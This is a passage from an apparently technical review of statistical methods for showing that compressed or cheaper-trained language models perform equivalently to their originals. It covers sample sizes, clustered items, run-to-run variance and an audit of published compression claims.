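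The contrast between MMLU and GPQA probably exaggerates the effect of the benchmark. All of Singh's MMLU and GSM8K data come from compressed models that volunteers made from 2023-era originals, while the data for the other five benchmarks in the table come from one company's more recent releases. The median discordance rate was 13.7% for the older group and 4.8% for the newer one, so testing a current, carefully compressed model on MMLU may require far fewer than 3,000 items. The benchmark still matters when the compression is the same. For the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, Kübler and colleagues found rates from 7.6% on GPQA to 18.9% on MATH. The IFEval and MMLU-Pro rows rest on only eight and five comparisons, so Singh treats them as a starting point until developers measure the rate on their own pair of models.

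### Few discordant items

The formulas above use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when the systems disagree on only a handful of items. When Kübler and colleagues moved the 8B model to different graphics processors, it gained four correct answers on the 756 items of MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, and lost none. The simple formula gives a 95% interval from +0.01 to +1.05 points, which excludes zero and would suggest that the new hardware improved the model. The exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125, the chance that four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

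If there are no discordant items, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, and the systems pass the equivalence test with any margin, on any number of items. But a cheaper system that is truly 2 points worse than the full one must disagree with it on at least 2% of items, and on 100 items it could show no disagreement up to 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a 2-point loss at the 5% level takes at least 149 items with no disagreements.

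One remedy is an exact calculation like this. Another is a score interval, which uses the standard error the data would have if the true difference were exactly at the bound. For 100 items with no disagreement and a bound of −2 points, that standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/100), or 1.4 points. The observed difference of zero is only 1.43 standard errors from the bound, so the test correctly does not rule out a true difference of −2 points.

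Small benchmarks are common. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list MLE Bench with 75 machine learning competitions and LiveBench with an average of 55 examples per task. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of between 3 and 100 items for each kind of comparison and checked how often the intervals contained the true value. For a single model on 100 items, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. Wilson's score interval, which standard software includes, worked well for a single model.

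Bowyer and colleagues found that, for two models tested on the same items, every non-Bayesian method they tried performed poorly on small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior distribution for the two accuracies and the correlation between the models. It performed well, but the simulated models were drawn from the same prior that the method assumed. In that prior, the two accuracies are unrelated and the correlation averages only about a third, which fits two unrelated models better than an original and its compressed copy. They did not test a paired score interval, so their results are not evidence against using one.

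### Questions that share a source

The standard error also assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The 1,000 items then contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same source, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a mathematics problem from one template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, the usual 95% interval contained the right value only 51% of the time. Under a rule from survey statistics, grouping multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1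 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. The correlation was about 0.74 for the templates, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks that shared a code repository.

These correlations are for one model's score. In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between values of D. It will often be lower, because a passage that is hard for both systems cancels out of the difference, but it can still change the result. Suppose the 4,000-item evaluation consisted of 800 passages with five questions each. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the interval becomes −1.87 to +0.27 points, which is still within a 2-point margin. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the lower end falls to −2.14, so the same scores no longer show equivalence.

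Clustered standard errors handle this without an assumed ρ. Each source gets a total, the sum of the deviations of D from the overall difference, so errors in the same direction accumulate. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by n. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, taken from a 2024 paper by Evan Miller. Another option is to resample whole sources. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling 200 groups of related comparisons instead of 1,200 single ones made intervals 11% to 27% wider. Offsetting a 27% increase in width takes about 60% more data.

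Both methods need a fair number of sources. In Qiu's experiments, resampling templates gave intervals that contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates. Resampling repositories gave intervals that contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Estimating ρ from earlier results on other templates or by other systems, and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, raised these rates to between 93% and 98%.

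The GPQA results of Kübler and colleagues count many questions two or three times, because their 1,192 items are the sum of the benchmark's three nested sets of 198, 448 and 546 questions. Their rule flags one 8-bit version of the 8B model with an overall loss of only 0.11 points, largely because the original alone was right on 17 GPQA items and the compressed model alone on 4. Those 21 disagreements come from fewer than 21 different questions, so the p-value of about 0.013 overstates the evidence against the compressed model.

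### Answers that vary between attempts

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others. If each system answers every question K times and the developer averages the results, the variance of the difference is

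(data variance + prediction variance/K)/n.

Averaging repeated answers removes prediction noise but not data noise. Prediction noise is larger for typical pairs of models, so averaging can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points with unpaired single answers to 8 with paired single answers, and to between 2 and 4 when the developer also averages repeated answers.

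For the compressed model, suppose that the variance of 0.12 consists of 0.08 prediction noise and 0.04 data noise. With eight answers to each question, the variance falls to 0.04 + 0.08/8 = 0.05, and the number of questions needed to show equivalence within 2 points falls from 2,570 to about 1,070. But each system must produce about 8,560 answers instead of 2,570. Adding questions is therefore better than repeated sampling unless good questions are scarce.

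Repeated answers to the same question must be averaged before the test. Treating eight answers to one question as eight separate items makes the standard error too small, for the same reason as with shared passages. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares how people and models revise their beliefs about a story, deals with both problems. It averages each model's repeated answers within an item, then resamples whole stories (221 stories covering 2,415 items), keeping the human and model scores for each story paired.

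Setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero is not a full substitute. It can change the model's average score, so the developer would be testing a different system from the one users get. It also doesn't remove all the noise. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, 1.3% of items changed.

### Graded scores

Translations, summaries and long answers are often scored on a scale instead of marked right or wrong. The two-by-two table then no longer applies, but the method still works with the variance of the per-item score differences (the cheaper system's score minus the full system's) in place of p_d − δ². Singh describes this extension but has no measured variances for graded benchmarks, so none of the counts in the table applies to them.

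*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests for equivalence in this way on translations scored from 0 to 100, comparing scores for the same text segment under two conditions with a margin of 3 points. The scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the two scores for a segment have a correlation of 0.5, their differences also have a standard deviation of 14, and 80% power requires (2.926 × 14/3)², or about 190 segments. Independent samples would require about twice as many under each condition. The researchers also ran a test for independent samples as a check and reached the same conclusions.

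Graded differences can be lopsided, with many small changes and a few answers that fail completely. A paired bootstrap avoids assuming that they follow a normal distribution. The developer draws n items at random with replacement, keeps each item's two scores together, calculates the mean difference, and repeats this several thousand times. Equivalence requires the 5th and 95th percentiles of these means to lie inside the bounds. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with environmental data, resamples in this way with 2,000 repetitions and 95% intervals. It draws whole tasks because the steps within a task are not independent. The bootstrap can't make up for a small benchmark, because it only redraws the items already in it. If a complete failure happens once in 200 tasks, a sample of 50 tasks will probably contain none, in which case the resamples won't either.

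For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores within items to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Swapping assumes that the systems are interchangeable, so this is again a test of whether they differ, not whether they are equivalent.

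## Claims about training with less data or compute

Suppose a developer trains a model on a tenth of the usual data, and it scores as well as a model trained on all of it. The developer could claim that this particular model performs as well as the full-data model. Testing that claim requires only the two models and enough shared test items, as with the compressed model in the earlier examples. The developer could instead make a claim about the method, that training on a tenth of the data works as well as training on all of it. People who rely on that claim will use the method to train their own models.

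Those models will differ from the developer's, because training is partly random. A random seed determines the order in which a model sees its examples and often the starting values of its parameters. If the method picks its tenth of the data at random, each repetition also uses different data. The unit of evidence for a method is therefore the run, meaning one complete training or compression with its own seed. Scoring a single pair of models on 50,000 items measures the gap between those two models precisely, but it doesn't show how much the gap would change if the developer retrained both.

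Each run should redraw everything that a new user of the method would draw at random. If all the runs train on the same randomly chosen tenth of the data, the result applies only to that tenth.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the developer trains with both methods using the same set of seeds and subtracts the scores, which gives one difference per pair of runs. If n of these differences have a standard deviation s, the 90% interval extends t·s/√n on each side of their average, where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For s = 0.6 points:

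| Paired runs | t | Interval extends (points) | Largest observed difference that passes a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | 1.01 | none |
| 5 | 2.13 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With three runs, even an observed difference of zero fails an equivalence test at a margin of 1 point. This happened in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), which compared ways of fine-tuning (training an existing model further) across separate devices. On the larger of two models, the 95% interval for the difference in loss (a measure of prediction error) between two methods ran from −0.0114 to +0.0114 over three seeds, so the observed difference was zero. But the same methods had differed by 0.0043 on the smaller model, and the paper acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish equivalence from a difference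 of that size.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If three differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. Some experiments with three runs pass just because the differences happen to fall close together. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 points and the methods are equally good, about 41% of experiments with three paired runs pass at a 1-point margin, compared with 84% of those with five. If the cheaper method is instead half a point worse, experiments with five runs pass less than half the time, and those with ten pass almost 80% of the time.

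Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, started from a failed equivalence test. An earlier study by Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the model separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, but TOST with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. Knopov and Shvai calculated that an experiment with two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, it would have needed 12 runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

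Pairing runs by seed is less reliable than pairing by item. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, but there is often no reason to expect a seed that works well with one training method to work well with another. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Across 15 shared seeds, the correlation between the two methods' scores was −0.36, so pairing made the interval wider. Unless the methods share something that affects their scores, such as the same sample of data, Welch's test on unpaired runs is a reasonable choice.

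### Combining variation between runs and between items

The simplest analysis averages the item scores within each run and applies TOST to the averages. Knopov and Shvai show that when each run has its own random sample of items, this analysis needs no separate correction for item noise, because the variation between runs already includes that noise.

Usually, however, all the runs are evaluated on the same benchmark, so the interval describes the difference between the methods on that benchmark only. If its questions happen to favor the cheaper method, they favor it in every run, so adding runs won't reduce the advantage and the spread between runs won't reveal it.

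A claim about a wider set of tasks needs a model with both sources of variation. For item i and pair of runs s, let

D = δ + r_s + q_i + e_si,

where D is the cheaper model's score on the item minus the full model's. Here r_s is the part of the difference specific to that pair of runs, q_i is the part specific to that item, and e_si is whatever remains. With n pairs of runs and N items, the standard error of the average difference is

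SE = √(σ_r²/n + σ_q²/N + σ_e²/(nN)).

Suppose that σ_r² is 0.25 squared points and that, on 4,000 items, σ_q²/N is 0.10 and σ_e²/N is 0.11. The paired run scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.11) = 0.6 points, as in the earlier example. The standard errors, in points, are:

| Paired runs | 4,000 items | 40,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
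| 10 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |

With one pair of runs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.50 however many items are used, and the developer wouldn't know that figure because estimating σ_r takes at least two pairs. Five pairs on 4,000 items reduce the standard error to 0.41. If the developer averages within runs and ignores the item term, the same five pairs give 0.27, which is correct for a claim about this benchmark but too small for a claim about similar questions in general.

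Statistical software can fit this as a mixed-effects model. A two-level bootstrap, which resamples both runs and items, is another option, but with only a few runs it has few to resample from.

### When another run reverses the winner

Singh ran a controlled experiment on how much one random draw of text can affect a comparison between two methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both compress a model's parameters to 4 bits each, using a sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how. For each of five random seeds, Singh drew 128 passages from the same source and gave both methods the same passages. Across four models and two benchmarks, the method that appeared better changed with the seed in five of the eight combinations.

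In five runs with different seeds, GPTQ's score minus AWQ's for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU was −1.6, −2.7, −4.7, +1.8 and −1.4 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions and the two versions disagreed on about 18% of them, so the standard error from the sampling of questions alone is about 0.36 points. A developer who ran only the first seed would have found AWQ ahead by 4.5 standard errors, and one who ran only the fourth would have found GPTQ ahead by 5.1. Each would have been right about the two compressed models they tested, but at least one would have been wrong to conclude that the same method is better in general. Across all five runs, the average difference is −1.7 points, with a 90% interval from −4.0 to +0.6.

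Two equally good methods would each win about half the time, so a reversal is not in itself evidence against equivalence. Equivalence depends on how large the differences are. Applying TOST with a margin of 2 points to the seed-by-seed differences Singh published shows equivalence in only one of the eight combinations, Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, with an interval from +0.2 to +1.1.

The standard deviations of the paired differences range from 0.5 to 3.4 points, so the 0.6 in the earlier example is optimistic. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, near the middle of that range, showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power takes about nine paired runs if there is no true difference. More questions would help in cases like GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions and item noise was about as large as the variation between seeds. On MMLU, seeds added more variation than items for every model.

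### Equivalence tests that did not resample training

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, and a router sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared five routing designs in small language models. They trained each design three times, but their equivalence test didn't use the repeated runs. Of the 10 pairs of designs, 5 were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03.

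They also trained a control model with a standard router. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five designs, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so the two were not equivalent at a margin of 0.03. The five designs were equivalent to one another, so this result shows that not every comparison passes the test. The comparison with the control matters most for judging the savings, since the five designs use 75% to 81% fewer routing parameters than the standard router.

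The test resampled 50 batches of validation text, so its intervals reflect variation in the text but not in training. Ternovtsii and Bilak also retrained one design with a second seed and compared the two models in the same way. The loss differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, so the test found a significant difference between two training runs of the same design.

Their conclusion about the five designs nevertheless holds up when checked against the scores they published for every run. The scores are perplexities (the exponential of the loss), and a difference of 0.03 in loss is about 1 unit of perplexity here. Welch intervals for the differences between designs, calculated from three runs per design, reach at most about 0.85, so all ten pairs still pass at a margin of 1. Three runs are enough here because the margin is large compared with the standard deviation within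 each design, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.25. However, the paper justifies the margin partly by the gaps it observed, which is weaker than fixing the margin beforehand.

Repeating an evaluation does not show how much results would vary if the model were trained again. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared two prompts to test whether encouraging a model to reason at greater length improves its accuracy on puzzles. Across twelve models, the encouragement raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The researchers applied TOST to the averages from three evaluation runs and found the two prompts equivalent within 5 points.

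Guo and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so their claim is about the particular models they tested, and the most useful evidence comes from the 5,000 puzzles. They couldn't run a paired test because they hadn't linked each puzzle's results under the two prompts. They had also set the temperature to zero, so the three runs differed only through small irregularities in servers and hardware. They say that the runs were not independent samples and that readers should treat the equivalence claim as "suggestive" until someone runs the paired test.

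### Studies that report parity from less training

Researchers who study fine-tuning often claim that a fraction of the data is enough. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on 50% of the data reach performance "highly comparable" to that of models trained on all of it. Accuracy levels off at or before the halfway mark for most selection methods, including random selection, which is a good reason to suspect that much of the data is redundant. But a curve can look flat despite a loss of a point or two, so showing equivalence would require an equivalence margin and a confidence interval calculated from repeated runs.

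Other studies report better results with less data. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models fine-tuned on a selected 10% of the examples beat models trained on the full set in nearly every evaluation. In direct comparisons of answers, the method's winning score was 21.5% higher than that of full training for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1% higher for Mistral. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% of the data all beat the full-data models on benchmarks, and suggests that the full set contains harmful noise.

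If these gains are real, the developer only needs to show non-inferiority, which is easy when the gain is large. But a gain from a single run of each method could be luck, so the developer still needs to repeat the runs.

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) discloses that each model in the main experiments was trained and evaluated only once. As a check on one dataset, the researchers repeated the grading of one model three times and trained two models three times each. The averages were close to the single-run results. The repeated training is evidence about the method on that dataset, but the repeated grading shows only that the grader was consistent.

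The best example of a run-level equivalence test on a cheaper method is in *MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026). LoRA fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model usually adds trainable parameters to every expert, but Manzoni added them only to the 25% of experts that each layer used most. This cut trainable parameters by 70% to 73% and training time by up to half, but not the amount of data. Manzoni set a margin of 2 points in advance and trained each version with eight seeds, on two models and three tasks: writing database queries (Spider), school mathematics (GSM8K) and choosing a sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). The 90% intervals below are calculated from the published 95% intervals.

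| Model and task | All experts (%) | 25% of experts (%) | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, Spider | 39.6 | 39.9 | +0.30 | −1.58 to +2.18 | No |
| OLMoE, GSM8K | 30.4 | 30.4 | −0.08 | −1.18 to +1.02 | Yes |
| OLMoE, HellaSwag | 80.5 | 80.7 | +0.17 | −0.54 to +0.88 | Yes |
| Qwen, Spider | 52.0 | 51.1 | −0.93 | −1.70 to −0.16 | Yes |
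| Qwen, GSM8K | 59.0 | 59.2 | +0.20 | −0.58 to +0.98 | Yes |
| Qwen, HellaSwag | 88.5 | 89.3 | +0.73 | +0.57 to +0.89 | Yes |

Five of the six comparisons passed. The sixth failed only because the cheaper method might be more than 2 points better, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin. Manzoni summarizes the loss in accuracy across the experiments as "essentially nothing", but the interval for Qwen on Spider lies entirely below zero, which points to a small real loss. No fixed number of runs suits every task, since eight runs gave an interval about twelve times as wide for OLMoE on Spider as for Qwen on HellaSwag.

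Repeated runs can also show that a method using less compute is worse. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* tested LoRA on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. In its main comparison, with learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. With learning rates selected for the task, every LoRA run was within 1 point of full fine-tuning's median. A claim that a method matches one using more compute therefore also depends on how carefully the developer tuned each method, and running more seeds at the same settings would not have revealed the effect of tuning.

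### When full training is too expensive to repeat

Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch ten times. However, developers can often afford to repeat the cheaper method, since ten runs on a tenth of the data cost about as much as one full run. They can then compare the average performance of the cheaper runs with that of the single full model.

Suppose the cheaper runs have a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.42/√10 = 0.13, and the 90% interval extends 0.24 points each way. That interval treats the full model's score as fixed, so it supports a claim only about that particular model, which may have come from a lucky or unlucky run. To make a claim about full training in general, the developer has to assume how much its scores vary between runs. If they vary as much as the cheaper method's, the standard error is 0.42 ×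 √(1 + 1/10) = 0.44, and the interval extends 0.81 points each way. With a 1-point margin, the observed difference has to be below 0.19 points to show equivalence.

Assuming equal spread is risky. The two methods' standard deviations differed fivefold in the LoRA study's main comparison, and by even more in the study of routing designs.

A small pilot or someone else's runs can also provide an estimate of the spread. Knopov and Shvai recommend caution when using a pilot to choose the number of runs, because a small one can easily underestimate the spread. Their experiments suggest planning with an upper confidence bound instead of the pilot's estimate. If three pilot differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 80% upper bound is about 1.3 points, and planning with that bound requires more than four times as many runs as planning with 0.6.

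Another option is to run both methods several times on a smaller model and once each at full size. The repeated runs support a claim about the smaller model, while the full-size pair is only a spot check. This design doesn't test the assumption that the methods remain equivalent as the model grows.

The claim has to match the runs:

| What the developer trained | What a passed equivalence test supports |
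|---|---|
| One model with each method | These two models score within the margin of each other |
| Ten cheaper models and one full model | The cheaper method's average score is within the margin of this full model's |
| Several small models with each method | The methods are equivalent for models of that size |
| Several full-size models with each method | The methods are equivalent at full size |

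In every case, the result applies only to the data, settings and benchmark that the developer used. The developer also has to report every run. If five runs with less data or compute have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, the best will score about half a point above the method's average. Comparing that run with a single full model could therefore hide a real loss of about half a point.

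## What published comparisons of cheaper and costlier models show

Most published comparisons of a compressed model with its original are too small to show either a loss or equivalence. Singh found this by applying an equivalence test with a 2-point margin to 1,707 of them. A few researchers have tested their own cheaper systems. Some found clear equivalence, while others' systems failed the test in ways that are easy to misread.

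### Compressed models on public benchmarks

Singh collected item-by-item results from two sources. The older set comes from the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and covers 2023 models that volunteers compressed. The newer set comes from the software company Red Hat, which compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 models and published its own evaluations. Each comparison compares one compressed model with its original on one task.

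| Result at a 2-point margin | Older community models | Newer vendor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Equivalent | 68 (4.9%) | 53 (17.2%) |
| Detectably different | 371 (26.5%) | 19 (6.1%) |
| Inconclusive | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because 8 older comparisons and 3 newer ones are both equivalent and detectably different.

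Many results are inconclusive largely because the comparisons split the benchmarks into small parts. MMLU has 57 subjects, and Singh counts each one separately. These subjects make up 1,311 of the 1,398 older comparisons and average only 246 questions. At that size, even a compressed model with the same score as the original can pass only if the two disagree on eight or fewer questions. At the older models' typical discordance rate of 13.7%, they would disagree on about 34. In the newer set, 192 of the 309 comparisons are single BBH tasks, which average 240 questions.

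Pooling the results across subjects for each model would settle nearly all the MMLU cases. With all 14,042 questions and a discordance rate of 14%, any observed difference above 0.62 points is significant and any below 1.48 points passes the equivalence test, so no result could be inconclusive. The 69% therefore applies to single subjects, and the same data could support much firmer conclusions about each model as a whole.

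The older models' 26.5% is far above the 5% or less that chance would produce, which means many of them really did differ from their originals. The newer releases' 6.1% is close to what chance alone could explain, and their typical observed gap of 0.9 points is about what noise would produce on 250 questions. These results do not show that the newer releases match their originals, because a true loss of half a point would look much the same.

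Both sets are too narrow to describe compression in general. The older set includes a compressed model only if people submitted both it and its original to the leaderboard, and the 1,311 MMLU comparisons come from only about 23 pairs of models. The newer set covers eight compressed models, all made and evaluated by the same company. The pass rate rose from 4.9% to 17.2% partly because the two sets use different benchmarks and partly because compression improved.

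Singh finalized the list of model pairs before calculating how often they disagreed, and kept only questions that both models had received in identical form. Of 2,055 possible comparisons, 248 were excluded, including 36 in which the leaderboard had tested the original and compressed models on entirely different questions. Readers could not tell this from the two scores alone. Programming errors also left 552 older comparisons out of an early version of the dataset. Restoring them raised the share of older models that differed detectably from 17.5% to 26.5%, so the rates depend heavily on which comparisons the dataset includes.

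### The audit of published claims

Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims to check whether each evaluation was large enough to support its claim. None of the claims had a margin stated in advance. Singh does not call any of them false and considers several very probably correct.

Singh registered the rules for choosing and judging the claims before calculating any results. A seventeenth candidate was excluded because its source made the claim only as a number in a table. The 16 remaining claims are not a random sample, so they can't show how common these faults are elsewhere.

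None of the 16 sources released item-level results for the tasks in its claim. Three Red Hat model cards came closest, with item-level results for other tasks.

Singh could not assess five of the claims. A Meta blog post and the paper on LLM.int8(), an 8-bit compression method, present their main evidence only in charts. Two documents from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, give no score for the original model. The AWQ paper's claim is about image captions, which are scored on a scale, and Singh's formula covers only answers marked right or wrong.

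For the other 11, Singh calculated how many items would give 80% power at a 2-point margin if the models truly performed equally well. The sources didn't include discordance rates, so Singh used rates from the collection of 1,707 comparisons. Ten of the 11 evaluations were large enough by this calculation, but two-sided equivalence needs about 1.39 times as many items as Singh's formula gives. The per-claim figures in the table include that correction. "High discordance" means the 75th percentile of the rates from the collection.

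| Source of the claim | Items used | Singh's requirement | Corrected requirement | Corrected, high discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ paper | 1,838 | 2,010 | 2,780 | 6,000 |
| SparseGPT paper | 12,410 | 1,841 | 2,550 | 8,370 |
| Wanda paper | 18,904 | 1,841 | 2,550 | 8,370 |
| SqueezeLLM paper | 14,042 | 2,255 | 3,120 | 5,350 |
| SmoothQuant paper | 18,300 | 866 | 1,200 | 1,710 |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM blog | 14,042 | 742 | 1,030 | 1,540 |
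| Red Hat card, Llama 3 | 28,659 | 2,081 | 2,880 | 5,050 |
| Red Hat cards, Llama 3.1 (four) | 42,701 each | 742 to 866 | 1,030 to 1,200 | 1,460 to 1,710 |

The same ten evaluations remain large enough even at high discordance, and at typical discordance they would also be large enough for a 1-point margin. The correction does change the conclusion about the GPTQ paper, whose evaluation had 1,838 items. Singh found this sufficient if discordance was at the 25th percentile, where the requirement was 1,364 items. The corrected requirement is about 1,890, so the evaluation is slightly too small even at that level of discordance.

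Even when an evaluation has enough items, a compressed model can fail the equivalence test if it has lost too much performance. Many of the item counts combine several benchmarks, so they support a claim about the overall score but not about each benchmark. The discordance rates for SparseGPT and Wanda are little more than guesses, because both methods remove parameters and Singh had to borrow the rates from models that store parameters at 4-bit precision.

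Even so, these ten evaluations were large enough for an equivalence test, which would have taken almost no extra work. For the largest, with 42,701 items, a reader could run a rough test without item-level results. If the two models' scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, and pairing the scores by item would only reduce it. Total scores within 1.5 points of each other would therefore be enough to show equivalence within 2 points.

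An earlier version of Singh's audit counted four evaluations as too small because it mistakenly treated the largest score change each source reported as that source's margin. Singh withdrew the count because those changes were measured results, not tolerances that anyone had chosen.

### A small model that sets an equalizer

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. They compared it with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o mini. Eleven listeners rated both systems' settings for 30 requests on a five-point scale, giving 660 ratings.

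The small model averaged 3.04 and GPT-4o mini 2.92. The estimated difference was 0.115 points in the small model's favor, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. With a margin of 0.25 points, the two systems are equivalent.

That verdict is fragile because the interval nearly reaches the upper bound and is probably too narrow. The analysis allows for harsh listeners and difficult requests, but not for one system handling a particular request better than the other. If one system does, listeners' preferences for that request will be correlated, like results on questions that share a source. A correlation of just 0.04 would widen the interval enough to fail the test.

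The evidence for non-inferiority is much stronger. Even if the standard error were three times as large, the data would still rule out a loss of 0.25 points, which is what matters to someone who wants to use the cheaper model.

### Faster networks for solving equations

Operator networks learn to solve differential equations, such as those that describe fluid flow. Wei, Chen and Stinis (2025), in *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks*, compared faster designs with an accurate but slow baseline.

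These networks make many small errors and a few very large ones, so the researchers used a rank-based version of TOST. For each test case, they subtracted the baseline's error from the faster network's. They then ranked these differences by size and added up the ranks separately for differences above and below the lower bound. If the total above the bound is much larger than the total below it, the test rejects the hypothesis that the median difference is at or below that bound. A matching test checks the upper bound.

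Errors in the table are percentages of the true solution's size, and a negative difference means the faster network was more accurate. The last column follows from the published p-values for the upper bound.

| Equation | Training time per step, share of baseline | Test cases | Margin | Median difference | Equivalent | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection | 56% | 100 | 0.10 | −0.006 | Yes | Yes |
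| Diffusion–reaction | 58% | 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.013 | Yes | Yes |
| Burgers, high viscosity | 46% | 500 | 0.01 | +0.025 | No | No |
| Burgers, medium viscosity | 45% | 500 | 0.06 | +0.012 | Yes | Yes |
| Burgers, low viscosity, design TF | 45% | 500 | 0.86 | −3.33 | No | Yes |
| Burgers, low viscosity, design BxTF | 60% | 500 | 0.86 | −4.80 | No | Yes |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 39% | 100 | 0.04 | −0.015 | No | Yes |

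Three of the seven comparisons show equivalence, and six show non-inferiority. In the two low-viscosity comparisons, the faster network fails the equivalence test because it is much more accurate than the baseline.

Wei and colleagues misread the failed equivalence test for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, as showing that the faster network was more accurate. The median difference lies inside the margin, so the result is inconclusive. The test may have failed partly because, as they describe the method, they ranked differences by their distance from zero instead of from the bound. That makes equivalence harder to show, so it does not undermine the three tests that passed.

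Their margin is harder to defend. They set it at a fifth of the baseline's smallest error on any test case, so that it would come from the data rather than from judgment. A larger test set would probably include an easier case, which would make the margin stricter even though the users' needs were the same. The researchers also picked each faster design for its low error on the same test cases, which favors it in the comparison. And a test of the median reveals little about rare failures. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, both networks had a few errors approaching 80%.

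### Shortened lists of probabilities

Developers also use equivalence tests to compare ways of measuring a model. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, but companies that sell access often reveal only the probabilities of the most likely ones. Leaving out the rest could distort measurements of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

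*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests whether full and shortened lists of probabilities give equivalent calibration error on multiple-choice questions. With a margin of 0.02, they were equivalent in all four setups, and the largest difference was 0.00006. Theory also predicts a tiny effect when the shortened list omits very little of the probability on the possible answers.

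The same researchers registered three other comparisons on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The margin was 0.015 in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. All three results were inconclusive. In one of them, a change of temperature, the interval excluded zero, which is evidence of a difference, but that difference could have been smaller or larger than the margin.

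The researchers did find clear non-equivalence when they changed how they combined probabilities into one confidence score. The calibration error changed by 0.15 to 0.29, at least seven times the 0.02 margin.

### Code models on a laptop

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compares models' file size and electricity use. Patodiya ran 24 compressed and uncompressed versions of one family of code models on a laptop, using 542 programming tasks and a margin of 3 points.

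At 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the 4-bit version was equivalent to the most precise version tested. At 3 billion, it was non-inferior, with an interval from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.1. At 0.5 billion, the data did not show even non-inferiority.

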